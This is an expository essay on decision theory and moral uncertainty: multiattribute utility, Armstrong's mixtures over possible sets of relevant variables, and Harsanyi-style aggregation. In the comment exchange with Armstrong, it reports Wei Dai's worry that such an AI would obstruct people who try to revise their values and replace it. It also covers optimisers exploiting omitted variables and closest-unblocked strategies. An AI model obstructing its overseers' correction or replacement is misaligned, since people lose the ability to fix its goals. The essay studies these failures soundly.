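# Combining utility functions when it is uncertain which variables matter

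## What it means not to know which variables matter

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options when it is uncertain what each will lead to. The standard method is to assign a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is, weight the numbers by probability, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires the agent to know which features of the world have value, and agents often do not. A planner may be sure that human health matters but unsure whether the lives of wild birds do. She may also suspect that something she has not considered matters. How she can still choose sensibly is a question for both decision theory and moral philosophy.

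### One number for each outcome

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything that might matter about it. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number means a stronger reason to bring that outcome about. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

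The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that illustrates the rule. A physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three possible drugs. Drug A will bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns death a utility of −100, a perfect cure +100 and partial relief +90. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90, while B and C each have 0, since each is as likely to cure as to kill. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs.

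The choice of zero and unit for the utilities does not affect the advice. If we add 100 to each utility and divide by 200, death becomes 0, a perfect cure 1 and partial relief 0.95. Drug A then scores 0.95 and the other two score 0.5, so drug A is still the best choice (own calculation). In general, a utility function U can be replaced by aU + b, where a is positive. Because the probabilities sum to one, every expected utility E becomes aE + b, and the order of the options does not change. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of rescaling.

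The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do carry information. On either scale, partial relief lies 95 per cent of the way from death to a perfect cure. If the utility of partial relief alone is lowered from +90 to −50, the three outcomes keep their order, but the gamble on B or C now has a higher expected utility than the safe drug, 0 against −50. So a utility function also represents the agent's attitude to risk. The freedom to rescale is harmless when there is only one utility function, but it causes difficulty when several have to be added together.

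### Utility over several variables

Most important outcomes have many features. A *variable* is a feature whose value can differ between outcomes, such as the cost of a project or the number of people it makes ill. An outcome is a list of values, one for each variable, and the number of possible lists grows very fast as variables are added. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, describe the choice between prenatal tests with five variables: which test the woman has, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether she loses or ends the pregnancy, what she learns about the fetus, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These five variables yield 108 outcomes, and interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour.

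Nobody can fill in a large utility function one outcome at a time, so it needs some structure. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Ralph Keeney judged two structures to be the practical ones when there are about four or more variables. He and Howard Raiffa set out both in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Both structures start by giving each variable a weight kᵢ and its own utility function uᵢ, which runs from 0 at the variable's worst level to 1 at its best.

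The *additive* form is a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ), with weights that sum to 1.

It is correct exactly when the agent cares only about each variable's separate probability distribution, and not about whether good values of different variables tend to occur together.

The *multiplicative* form allows for interaction. With two variables it is

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + k·k₁k₂·u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂),

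and with more variables it follows the same pattern, 1 + k·u(x) being the product of all the terms 1 + k·kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ). Its condition is weaker: the agent's preferences between gambles on any group of variables must not depend on the levels at which the remaining variables stand. The constant k is not a free choice, because the best outcome must come out at 1. If the weights sum to less than 1, k is positive and the variables reinforce each other. If they sum to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0, and having one good thing makes the next worth less.

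Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example in which being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, healthy and poor 2, sick and wealthy 1, and sick and poor 0. Suppose one gamble gives each of the four combinations a 25 per cent chance, and another gives an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither. Both gambles offer a 50 per cent chance of health and a 50 per cent chance of wealth, so an additive function would give them the same expected utility. But their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, because this agent values having both more than the sum of having each alone. No weighted sum can express that preference, but the multiplicative form can. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.4 for health and 0.2 for wealth, k is 5, and the interaction term adds another 0.4 when both are present (own calculation).

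### Four kinds of ignorance

All of this assumes that somebody can supply the variables, the weights and the form. A public project shows how each can be in doubt. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) describes a study that Keeney, Raiffa and others carried out for the Mexican Ministry of Public Works in the summer of 1971, to choose a strategy for the capital's main airports. The utility function had six variables: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport. The doubts that follow are invented.

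**Whether a listed variable matters.** Suppose an official adds a seventh variable, the number of wild birds that would lose their nesting ground. Her colleagues agree on the number but cannot decide whether the birds' loss matters in itself. The number is then a *candidate variable*, a listed feature that might have value. If the true utility function depends on it, it is also a *value-relevant variable*. The ministry can express its doubt as a *credence*, the probability it assigns to a hypothesis, in this case that the birds' loss matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a purer example, someone who is certain that welfare has value but uncertain whether beauty does.

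Everyone at the ministry agrees that noise is bad, but they disagree about how many minutes of extra travel it would be worth to spare a district the noise. They are uncertain how much each variable matters, which is uncertainty about the weights kᵢ. To find the weight of noise, decision analysts ask an official to compare two options. The first is an airport with the best possible noise level and the worst possible level of everything else. The second is a lottery that gives either the best level of everything or the worst level of everything. The weight of noise is the chance of getting the best levels at which the official would be indifferent between the two options.

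Not knowing the weights is sometimes harmless. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, proved that if the utility function is additive, a plan that does at least as well as another on each variable taken singly also does at least as well overall, whatever the weights are. The guarantee fails for a function that multiplies the scores on the variables. In their counterexample, the first plan always scores 1 on one of two variables and 0 on the other, and each variable is equally likely to get the 1. The second plan does the same half of the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. The first plan has the higher expected score on each variable, 1/2 against 5/12, but the product of its two scores is always 0, while the second plan's product averages 1/18. Uncertainty about the weights therefore matters much less to someone who is sure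 that the utility function is additive.

I would distinguish doubt about whether a variable matters from doubt about how much it matters, although the first can look like an extreme case of the second in the additive form, where a variable that does not matter has zero weight. Someone who gives even odds to the birds counting for a lot or for nothing is in a different state of mind from someone who is sure they count for a little, even if the average weight is the same.

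We may be uncertain about the way in which a variable matters. Take safety, measured as a margin above or below a minimum standard. It could be a *linear variable*, which adds value in proportion to its amount, so each step of safety is worth the same and the ministry can trade it against cost. It could be a *necessary variable*, whose loss removes the value of the linear variables. Below the minimum, nobody may use the airport, so its capacity and convenience are worth nothing. Or it could be a *disaster variable*, which brings a steeply growing penalty once it goes negative.

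It is easy to underestimate how much these readings differ. Suppose the rest of the airport is worth 100, and the disaster penalty is 2 at one step below the standard and doubles with every further step. At one step below, the whole project is worth 99 on the linear reading, 0 on the necessary reading and 98 on the disaster reading. At ten steps below, the figures are 90, 0 and −924 (own calculation). The necessary reading is the harshest just below the standard, but the disaster reading becomes harsher further down because its penalty grows without limit, while the necessary reading can only reduce the project's value to zero. A variable can also belong to more than one class, as happiness would if ordinary ups and downs traded off smoothly but deep misery was a catastrophe.

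**Whether something is missing from the list.** Suppose there is an old burial ground under the cheapest site, and nobody drawing up the list thought of burial grounds. The ministry then has no hypothesis about burial grounds to assign a credence to. It may well suspect that its list is incomplete, but it still would not know what to protect.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explained why an omission of this kind can do more damage than its size suggests. He was writing about AI systems whose designers specify the utility function. If the objective depends on only k of the world's n variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", because the objective gives those variables no weight. If building the runway through the burial ground saves even a trivial sum, the highest-scoring plan will do so, since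 destroying the burial ground doesn't lower the score. If people cared about the burial ground, the solution may be very bad by their own standards. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

A *proxy* is a function that an agent maximises in place of the true utility function. A *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the loss of true utility that comes from maximising a proxy hard. Missing variables are the most obvious source of Goodhart effects, but there are others. If a ministry considers the birds and then removes them from the function, they are as unprotected as the burial ground. If it treats safety as linear when it is necessary, it may give up the last of its safety margin for a large enough saving. But the ministry knows about the birds and the safety margin, unlike the burial ground, so it can build its doubts about them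 into the function it maximises.

All four differ from uncertainty about facts. The ministry also does not know how many passengers will come or how loud future aircraft will be, but the 1971 study dealt with such questions separately, by estimating probabilities for the levels of each variable. One test is whether the uncertainty would remain if the ministry had a complete and accurate record of what would happen at every site. Such a record would settle its questions about passengers and noise, but not whether the birds count in themselves. Whether fewer birds would mean more insects and so more disease is a question of fact about health, which is already on the ministry's list. Whether birds can suffer is also a question of fact, at least on most views, but whether their suffering counts, if it occurs, is a question of value.

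### Where the question came from

Decision analysts encountered uncertain utilities in practice. A doctor advising on prenatal tests, for example, does not know what her patient wants, and a full interview takes hours. Chajewska and Koller proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome as a *random variable*, a quantity with a probability distribution over its possible values. They estimated the distribution from a database of other people's utility functions, assuming that the population falls into several groups whose members have similar values. A new patient's answers then narrow the distribution, and the doctor can work out whether another question is worth asking.

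The mathematics of random utilities applies both here and to the ministry's problem, but the probabilities have to come from different sources. A patient's preferences are facts about her, and she can report them, though not always consistently. Someone who wonders whether beauty has value is not trying to find out her own preferences, and it is unclear what database would help.

Philosophers call this second problem *moral uncertainty*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. The debate revived late in the twentieth century, partly over abortion, and has grown since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its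 Consequences* (2000). Some philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject its premise because they think what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her credences about them. Harman worries that otherwise ignorance of basic morality would become an excuse. The usual reply is that nobody knows for sure which principles are true, and people still have to decide what to do. I find this reply persuasive, but it does not show that credences about value should work exactly like credences about facts.

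In AI, the same doubt became a design problem, because someone who builds a system to pursue an objective must specify the objective before knowing whether it is right. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posed the question in its present form in 2021. He supposed that the designers have listed all the variables and sorted them into linear, necessary and disaster variables, but do not know which ones matter. This sets aside the problem of missing variables, and the remaining question has a definite mathematical answer once the credences are set.

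## Averaging over the possible sets of relevant variables

An agent may have a list of variables but not know which of them matter. For each set of variables that might be the relevant one, it can write down a *candidate utility function*, the one that would be correct if exactly those variables mattered. It then weights each candidate by its credence that the corresponding set is the relevant one, and adds them up. The agent maximises this sum, the *mixture*, like any other utility function.

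### A robot among unknown objects

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the idea with a robot on a grid. The robot has to reach a square with a flag and loses one point for every turn it spends elsewhere. With no other penalty, it takes the shortest route and crushes whatever is in the way, including a baby. If the designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies, the robot steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an optimiser responds to a ban on one bad action by changing its plan just enough to get around the ban.

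Armstrong's remedy is for the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. He puts it on a new grid with six types of object whose value it does not know. From examples that people have labelled, it has learned that they value about one object in six, and that a valued object is worth a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore costs 10 points with probability 1/6. The best route takes nine penalised turns and runs over two objects, so its expected reward is

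−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33.

The robot never finds out whether either object mattered. It only has to compare the risk of crushing something that matters with the length of the detour. If p is the probability that an object matters, sparing it is worth up to 10p extra turns, which is one whole turn when p is 1/6 and three when p is 1/3. Armstrong's robot keeps its route at 1/6, but at 1/3 it changes route and crushes only one object, so the second route must be two or three turns longer than the first (own calculation). If people valued still more of the objects, or valued some of them at more than 10 points, the robot would take the longest route and touch nothing.

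Armstrong considered a probability of 1/3 because people tend to be overconfident about their own values. They might start by guessing that they care about one object in twelve, then raise the guess to one in nine and finally one in six as the robot crushes too many, when in hindsight they care about one in three. A robot that keeps track of these corrections can extrapolate from them and move to 1/3 by itself. Armstrong compared this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after allowing for that tendency, which people can correct by looking at how long similar projects took. So the credences in a mixture need not be the designers' first guesses, though Armstrong admitted that his general procedure for learning every kind of uncertainty was still more of an aspiration than a method.

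In the comments on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI of this kind would spend resources on values that people might have but don't. If the uncertainty never went away and the AI controlled a large part of the world's resources, the waste could be astronomical. Armstrong agreed that the uncertainty would never fully go away. He wanted only to make the range of candidates wide enough to include a decent utility function, not necessarily the best one, so that maximising would not end in disaster.

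Wei Dai replied that waste on that scale could itself be the disaster, unless people could shut the AI down in time. In that case the AI's safety would depend mostly on their ability to shut it down. He also thought that the AI would obstruct people who tried to resolve their own doubts, because their values would then move away from the mixture and they would want to change or replace the AI.

Armstrong answered that hedging brings a known loss, which can be worth accepting to avoid the likely failure of maximising one wrong guess. The loss is smaller if, as he believes, human values have diminishing returns in resources, because half the resources then bring more than half of the achievable value. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, at least for those who share his belief about diminishing returns, but it does not address the point about obstruction. An agent whose credences respond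 to evidence will recalculate its mixture when it learns something about value, so it has a reason to learn that an agent with a permanently fixed mixture lacks. Armstrong's proposal was closer to a fixed mixture, since he described the uncertainty as a "fuzziness" in human concepts that would remain even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains.

### The mixture for three kinds of variable

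Every object in the grid world matters in the same way, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Armstrong's 2021 essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* extends the averaging to necessary and disaster variables. The set V₁ contains N₁ possible linear variables. V₂ contains N₂ possible necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, and V₃ contains N₃ possible disaster variables, such as suffering. The agent knows that exactly n₁, n₂ and n₃ of the variables in the respective sets matter, but not which ones.

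Let σ stand for one way of choosing n₁ variables from V₁, n₂ from V₂ and n₃ from V₃, and call the three chosen groups σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. If this selection is the right one, the utility function is

U_σ = (sum of v over σ₁) × (product of H(v) over σ₂) − (sum of e^(−v) over σ₃).

H is a step function, equal to 0 when v is zero or negative and to 1 when v is positive. The product is therefore 1 until a necessary variable in the selection is lost, and 0 after that. The last term is the disaster penalty, which here grows exponentially. (The formula as first published took the product over the wrong group, and a reader's list of misprints corrects it.)

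Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from N, so that C(4, 2) is 6. The number of possible selections is C(N₁, n₁) × C(N₂, n₂) × C(N₃, n₃). An agent with no idea which selection is right gives them all the same credence, and its mixture is the plain average:

U = (sum of U_σ over all selections) ÷ [C(N₁, n₁) × C(N₂, n₂) × C(N₃, n₃)].

This sum can have an enormous number of terms, but there is a shortcut, which is to count how often each variable appears.

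Each selection that contains a given disaster variable v also contains n₃ − 1 of the other N₃ − 1 disaster variables. The share of selections that contain v is therefore C(N₃ − 1, n₃ − 1) ÷ C(N₃, n₃), which simplifies to n₃/N₃, so v contributes −(n₃/N₃)e^(−v) to the mixture. The fraction n₃/N₃ is the probability that v matters. For example, if two of six indistinguishable variables matter, each has a one in three chance of being among them.

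The same counting shows that each linear variable appears in a share n₁/N₁ of the selections, so it contributes (n₁/N₁)v as long as all the necessary variables are positive.

Now suppose that one necessary variable is lost. This variable counts in a share n₂/N₂ of the selections, and in those the linear variables contribute nothing. The loss makes no difference in the other selections, so the linear part of the mixture shrinks to 1 − n₂/N₂ of its former size.

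The essay works this out for a single loss. If m candidate variables are lost, the surviving share is C(N₂ − m, n₂) ÷ C(N₂, n₂), the proportion of selections that include none of them (own calculation). For example, when two of four candidates are necessary, one loss leaves half of the linear value and two losses leave a sixth. Three losses leave nothing, because any two of the four then include a lost one.

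With s for the surviving share, the whole mixture is

U = s × (n₁/N₁) × (sum of v over V₁) − (n₃/N₃) × (sum of e^(−v) over V₃).

Although every candidate function treats the necessary variables as all or nothing, losing one of them in the averaged function only reduces utility by a percentage, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

### Two outcomes compared

For example, suppose two of four linear candidates matter, one of three necessary candidates matters, and one of two disaster candidates matters. There are then 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 candidate utility functions (own calculation).

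In outcome A, each linear variable stands at 10, all the necessary variables are positive, and both disaster variables stand at 0. In outcome B, each linear variable stands at 20, but one necessary variable is lost. The mixture scores them as follows:

A: 1/2 × 40 − 1/2 × 2 = 19

B: 2/3 × 1/2 × 80 − 1/2 × 2 ≈ 25.7

The agent prefers B. Each disaster variable carries a penalty of 1 even at zero, because e⁰ is 1, but this takes one point off both outcomes, so it doesn't affect the choice.

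The average hides a large spread in the scores for outcome B. Outcome A scores 19 points under all 36 candidates, while B scores 39 under 24 of them and −1 under the other 12. By choosing B, the agent doubles the linear variables but accepts a one in three chance that it has made them worthless. An agent that compared the outcomes by their lowest scores would choose A.

B looks reckless if the lost variable is the existence of conscious minds. But most people are far more than one-third confident that a world without minds would be worthless, and with their credences the mixture would not favor B. If the linear variables double, B is better only when the credence that the lost variable is necessary is below one half. If that credence stays at one third, B is better as long as the linear variables each rise above 15. Someone who accepts the one-third credence and still finds B reckless is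 objecting to the averaging itself, not to the numbers used in it.

Losing a second of the three necessary variables would change the agent's mind, because only a third of the linear value would remain. With 20 points on each linear variable, the total would be just 12.3. Each linear variable would have to rise above 30 to compensate.

### When the credences are unequal

A realistic agent would find some candidate variables more plausible than others, rather than knowing exactly how many matter and having no idea which. Armstrong notes that the uniform average is a special case, and that in general the agent needs a probability distribution over all the subsets of each list. That is a lot to specify, since a list of 20 candidates has more than a million subsets.

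For the linear and disaster variables, the agent can avoid most of this work, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. It needs only each variable's *inclusion probability*, the credence that the variable matters, which replaces n₁/N₁ or n₃/N₃. In the grid world, for example, the expected penalty for crushing two objects was 10 × (2/6), and it would have been the same if the two objects were certain to matter together or certain not to matter together.

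The shortcut fails for the necessary variables because they enter through a product. The linear value remains only if none of the lost variables is necessary. The probability of this is a joint probability, which depends on how the agent's doubts about the different variables are related.

Suppose there are three necessary candidates, each with an inclusion probability of 1/3. The table gives the share of linear value that remains under three beliefs about them (own calculation).

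| Belief about the three candidates | One lost | Two lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is necessary | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Each is necessary or not, independently | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| All are necessary or none is | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The first belief would suit someone who thinks that a good life has one essential ingredient but cannot decide whether it is consciousness, freedom or companionship. Losing all three means losing the essential one, so the surviving share is 0. The last belief would suit someone who wonders whether anything is essential. These two rows are the extremes, because with these inclusion probabilities, any belief must give a surviving share between 0 and 0.667 when all three are lost.

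These differences affect behaviour. Under the first belief, the second and third losses are as bad as the first, so the agent has just as much reason to protect what remains. Under the last belief, the agent has no reason to protect the other two variables after losing one, because if they were necessary, the first loss has already done all the damage. An agent that considered only how likely each variable was to matter could not tell these cases apart.

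Credences about linear variables may also be tied to credences about necessary ones. Suppose a linear variable stands at 10 and has an even chance of mattering, and a lost variable has an even chance of being necessary. If the two questions are independent, the linear variable adds 2.5 points to the mixture. If one moral theory makes both variables count and its only rival makes neither count, the linear variable adds nothing, because whenever it matters, the loss has made it worthless. If one theory makes only the linear variable count and its rival makes only the lost variable count, the linear variable adds 5 (own calculation). Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is often a poor one because moral theories usually have implications for many variables at once.

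### Doubtful signs and doubtful numbers

An agent may also be unsure whether a variable is good or bad. Some people think the lives of most wild animals contain more suffering than pleasure. If they are right, a ministry that destroys a nesting ground may be doing some good. The agent can represent this doubt by listing the variable twice, once as v and once as −v. The net weight of v in the mixture is then the probability that it is good minus the probability that it is bad, assuming it would matter equally either way.

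When the two probabilities are equal, the variable drops out of the mixture, as if nobody had ever thought of the birds. The ministry would then clear the nesting ground to save a trivial sum. This choice follows from its credences and is consistent. But if the ministry expects to learn more about the lives of birds, it has a reason to wait, because it could clear the ground later but could not easily bring the birds back.

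Disaster variables don't cancel in this way. If both large positive and large negative values might be disastrous, the penalty is proportional to e^(−v) + e^v, which is lowest at zero, so the agent will try to keep the variable near zero. Armstrong uses the same method to keep a variable between two limits a and b, by entering v − a and b − v as separate disaster variables.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that the agent's mistakes about n₁, n₂ and n₃ are fairly harmless, because they only multiply parts of the utility function by a constant. He is largely right about n₁, since an error there scales all the linear variables alike and leaves the trade-offs between them unchanged. An error in n₃ also has little effect. Doubling the weight on a disaster variable is equivalent to lowering the variable by about 0.7 units, so the agent will keep only a slightly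 larger safety margin than it should (own calculation).

Mistakes about n₂ can be more serious. Suppose two of the three necessary candidates in the earlier example really matter, not one. Outcome B then scores 12.3 and outcome A still scores 19, so A is now the better choice. An agent that wrongly believed n₂ to be 1 would choose B and lose about 6.7 points. An agent that made the opposite mistake would lose the same amount (own calculation).

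The loss is still limited compared with the Goodhart effects of omitting or misclassifying a variable, but these errors can reverse a decision, so "harmless" is too strong a word for them.

### Means and ends on the same list

The averaging assumes that each variable on the list might matter in itself. But lists of objectives often include things that matter only because of their effects. If the effects are on the list too, the agent counts the same value twice.

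Suppose that losing the birds would subtract 10 points for human health, through insects and disease. The ministry also has a credence of 1/4 that the birds matter in themselves, in which case losing them would subtract another 20 points. The correct total is −10 − 5 = −15. An official who is worried about the insects might enter the 10 points of disease under "birds" as well, which would bring the total to −25. Or she might decide that the birds obviously matter, because of the disease, and raise their inclusion probability to 1, which would bring the total to −30 (own calculation). In both cases she has wrongly used the disease as evidence that the birds matter in themselves.

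The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) similarly advises listing what people need, not the ways of achieving it. A plan for a training centre can divide "maximise training capacity" into indoor and outdoor capacity, since these are two kinds of capacity. It should not add "maximise the number of trainers", which is only one way to increase capacity. Judit Lienert, of the Swiss water research institute Eawag, and her co-authors used diagrams of means and ends, among other tools, to shorten the long lists of objectives from two completed environmental projects.

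A more exact treatment comes from Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*. He starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. He then defines the value of x given y as what x adds when y is already in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

His proposed condition is that, once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, nothing except possibly its own causes should change how much value it adds. For instance, if a headache pill turns out to have no effect on headaches, whether someone has a headache should no longer affect the value of taking the pill.

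Vassend proves that under this condition total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and that each term is the value of the variable given its direct effects. A variable that matters only as a means has a term of zero, but it can stay in the graph, where it helps to predict what will happen.

He illustrates the sum with an antibiotic that can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, both of which affect how long the patient stays in hospital and how well she ends up. In his invented figures, high welfare is worth 100 points, symptom relief adds 10, and giving the antibiotic adds 5 when it brings relief without an adverse reaction. A patient for whom everything goes well, including a short stay, therefore scores 115 (own calculation from his figures), of which the antibiotic's own term contributes only 5. An analyst who also credited the antibiotic with the recovery, while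 keeping welfare on the list of relevant variables, would count the 100 points twice.

In a mixture, a variable's inclusion probability should therefore be the probability that the variable would still matter if all its effects stayed the same. Vassend's causal condition can help an agent write each candidate utility function correctly, but it does not supply these probabilities. He excludes abstract claims, such as the truth of utilitarianism, from his graphs because they cannot be causes or effects.

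The method also requires the graph to include every effect that two variables share. A person may value orange juice and her medication separately until she learns that together they produce a nasty side effect. She then has to add the side effect to the graph and revise her values for both. Vassend assumes that the agent knows the graph and leaves uncertainty about it to future work. This is a real limitation for the ministry, which may be as unsure about insects and disease as it is about the moral importance of birds.

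### Averaging over unknown weights

Decision analysts have used the same kind of averaging for a related problem, in which the relevant variables are known but their weights are not. *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods* (Roszkowska, 2013) surveys several ways of assigning the weights, two of which average over all possible weights.

The first case assumes complete ignorance about the weights. With two variables, the weights must sum to 1, so the possible pairs lie on a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If every point on the line is equally likely, the average is the midpoint, and each variable gets a weight of 1/2. With n variables, each gets 1/n. An agent with no information who averages over all possible weights therefore arrives at the familiar practice of weighting everything equally.

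The second assumes that the agent knows the order of the weights and nothing else. If the first of two variables has the larger weight, that weight lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Its average is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the other. For n variables, the average weight of the one in position j is

w_j = (1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n).

Analysts call these *rank-order centroid weights* because they lie at the centroid, or centre of mass, of the region of weights that respect the order. For three variables, this region is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The centroid of a triangle is the average of its corners, so the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111 (own calculation).

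Ranking the criteria by importance can make a big difference to the decision. In Roszkowska's example with five options and five criteria, one option comes first under equal weights, with a score of 0.600. Under rank-order centroid weights it scores 0.290 and comes last, because it does well only on the three least important criteria.

The analyst needs to rank the improvements from the worst level to the best level of each criterion. The Government Analysis Function warns against ranking criteria by how important they sound. Safety, for example, should have a small weight if the options hardly differ in safety, even though it may sound more important than anything else.

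When the utility function is additive, an agent can replace uncertain weights with their averages without changing how it ranks options, which is also why the linear part of Armstrong's mixture depends only on inclusion probabilities. An agent that is sure only one of three variables matters, but has no idea which, will therefore rank every option the same way as an agent that is sure all three matter equally.

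The evidence is mixed on how well the averages match people's actual weights. Barron and Barrett's *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) compared three formulas that turn a ranking into weights. All three were surprisingly good at picking the best option, and rank-order centroid weights were the most accurate. But *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, which tested eight methods against a large sample of weights elicited from real people, found that the centroid method did relatively poorly. The rank sum method, in which the weights fall in equal steps (0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 for three variables), did better, so real weights may be more even than centroid weights.

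*A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* suggests that the disagreement arose because many of the earlier comparisons generated the "true" weights at random, and which method did best depended entirely on how the researchers defined the set of possible weights. Rank-order centroid weights are the correct average for one particular distribution. If people's weights follow another distribution, there is no reason to expect the centroid to be right.

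The same problem affects Armstrong's uniform average. An agent that knows nothing about which of three variables are necessary might treat all eight subsets as equally likely. Or it might treat the subset sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 as equally likely, and all subsets of the same size as equally likely. Both methods give each variable an inclusion probability of 1/2. But if all three variables are lost, the surviving share of linear value is 1/8 with the first method and 1/4 with the second (own calculation). So an agent that claims complete ignorance still has to choose between these methods.

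## The case for a weighted sum, and the choice of a common scale

An agent with several candidate utility functions could add them, multiply them, follow the one it finds most credible, or favour options that don't score very low on any of them. The main argument for adding them comes from welfare economics, where the same problem is how to combine the utility functions of a society's members into one for the whole society.

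### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that two assumptions settle the form of the answer. The first is that the members rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society does so too. The second is the *Pareto condition*: society is indifferent between two lotteries when every member is, and ranks one at least as high as another when every member does. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum,

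U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

with no negative weights. (An added constant would make no difference to any choice.)

For example, suppose outcome X has utility 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, Y has 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and Z has 0.5 for each. An even lottery between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, the same as Z. Both are indifferent between the lottery and Z, so society must be too. Since society also ranks by expected utility, its utility for Z must be halfway between its utilities for X and Y. Multiplying Ann's and Ben's utilities would break this rule, because the product is 0 for X and Y but 0.25 for Z.

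The general proof extends the same step to every lottery. Because of the Pareto condition, society's expected utility depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. When we mix two lotteries, their lists mix in the same proportion, and so must society's expected utility. The only functions that preserve every such mixture are linear, that is, weighted sums.

To apply the theorem to one uncertain agent, we replace the people with candidate utility functions. The Pareto condition then requires the agent to rank one option at least as high as another if every candidate it has some credence in does so. This is hard to deny. The assumption about expected utility is more open to doubt. In the case of people, the usual objection is that society might prefer Z on grounds of fairness, because neither Ann nor Ben ends up with nothing. That objection is weaker here because, if only one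 candidate is correct, a low score on the others is not unfair to anyone.

*Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) distinguishes two of Harsanyi's theorems. In the Aggregation Theorem, given above, the weights are abstract coefficients. In the Impartial Observer Theorem, someone ranks lotteries without knowing which member of society she will be, and the weight on each member's utility is her probability of being that person. The second is the closer parallel, because an agent's credence in a candidate can replace the probability of being a certain person. Stefan Riedener (2020) adapted Harsanyi's work to uncertainty about value, and Dietrich and Jabarian describe the result as a sophisticated defence of maximising expected value. Roughly, he requires each candidate and the agent's overall ranking to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the overall ranking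 to respect agreement among the candidates.

None of this determines the weights. A weight of 0.3 might come from a credence of 0.3 in a utility function, or from a credence of 0.1 in the same function multiplied by three. The agent would make the same choices in both cases.

### Policies instead of preferences

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility. An agent with several competing values may not, and Nisan Stiennon's essay *A fungibility theorem* (2013) gives a reason why it should. Stiennon credits the essay's theorem to Stuart Armstrong.

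The agent chooses a *policy*, a plan for the rest of its life that covers everything it might observe. Each of its values assigns a number to each policy, for instance the expected welfare of its family or of all mammals. The agent can also pick between two policies at random, so that for any policies p and q and any probability λ there is a policy r with

vᵢ(r) = λvᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)vᵢ(q) for every value vᵢ.

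A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. The theorem is that every Pareto optimal policy maximises c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some non-negative constants c₁, …, cₙ that are not all zero.

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores on the values. Because the agent can randomise, the points form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a policy is Pareto optimal, no point in the region scores higher than it on every value. The points that would score higher on every value form a second convex region, which does not overlap the first. A flat surface can therefore separate the two regions, and its slope gives the constants. The ratio of two constants is the rate at which the agent trades one value for the other.

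Wei Dai objected that the constants depend on which options are available. An agent might make a Pareto optimal choice every time and still not maximise any fixed weighted sum. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between 2 units of health and 1 unit of birdlife, and on another occasion tosses a coin to choose between 1 unit of health and 2 of birdlife. The first toss maximises a weighted sum only if a unit of birdlife counts twice as much as a unit of health, and the second only if it counts half as much.

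But this agent does badly if it can plan ahead. Its coin tosses yield an expected 1.5 units of each good over the two occasions, whereas taking the health first and the birdlife second would yield 2 units of each (own calculation). The coin-tossing rule is Pareto optimal on each occasion but not as a policy for both, which is the reason for applying the theorem to policies.

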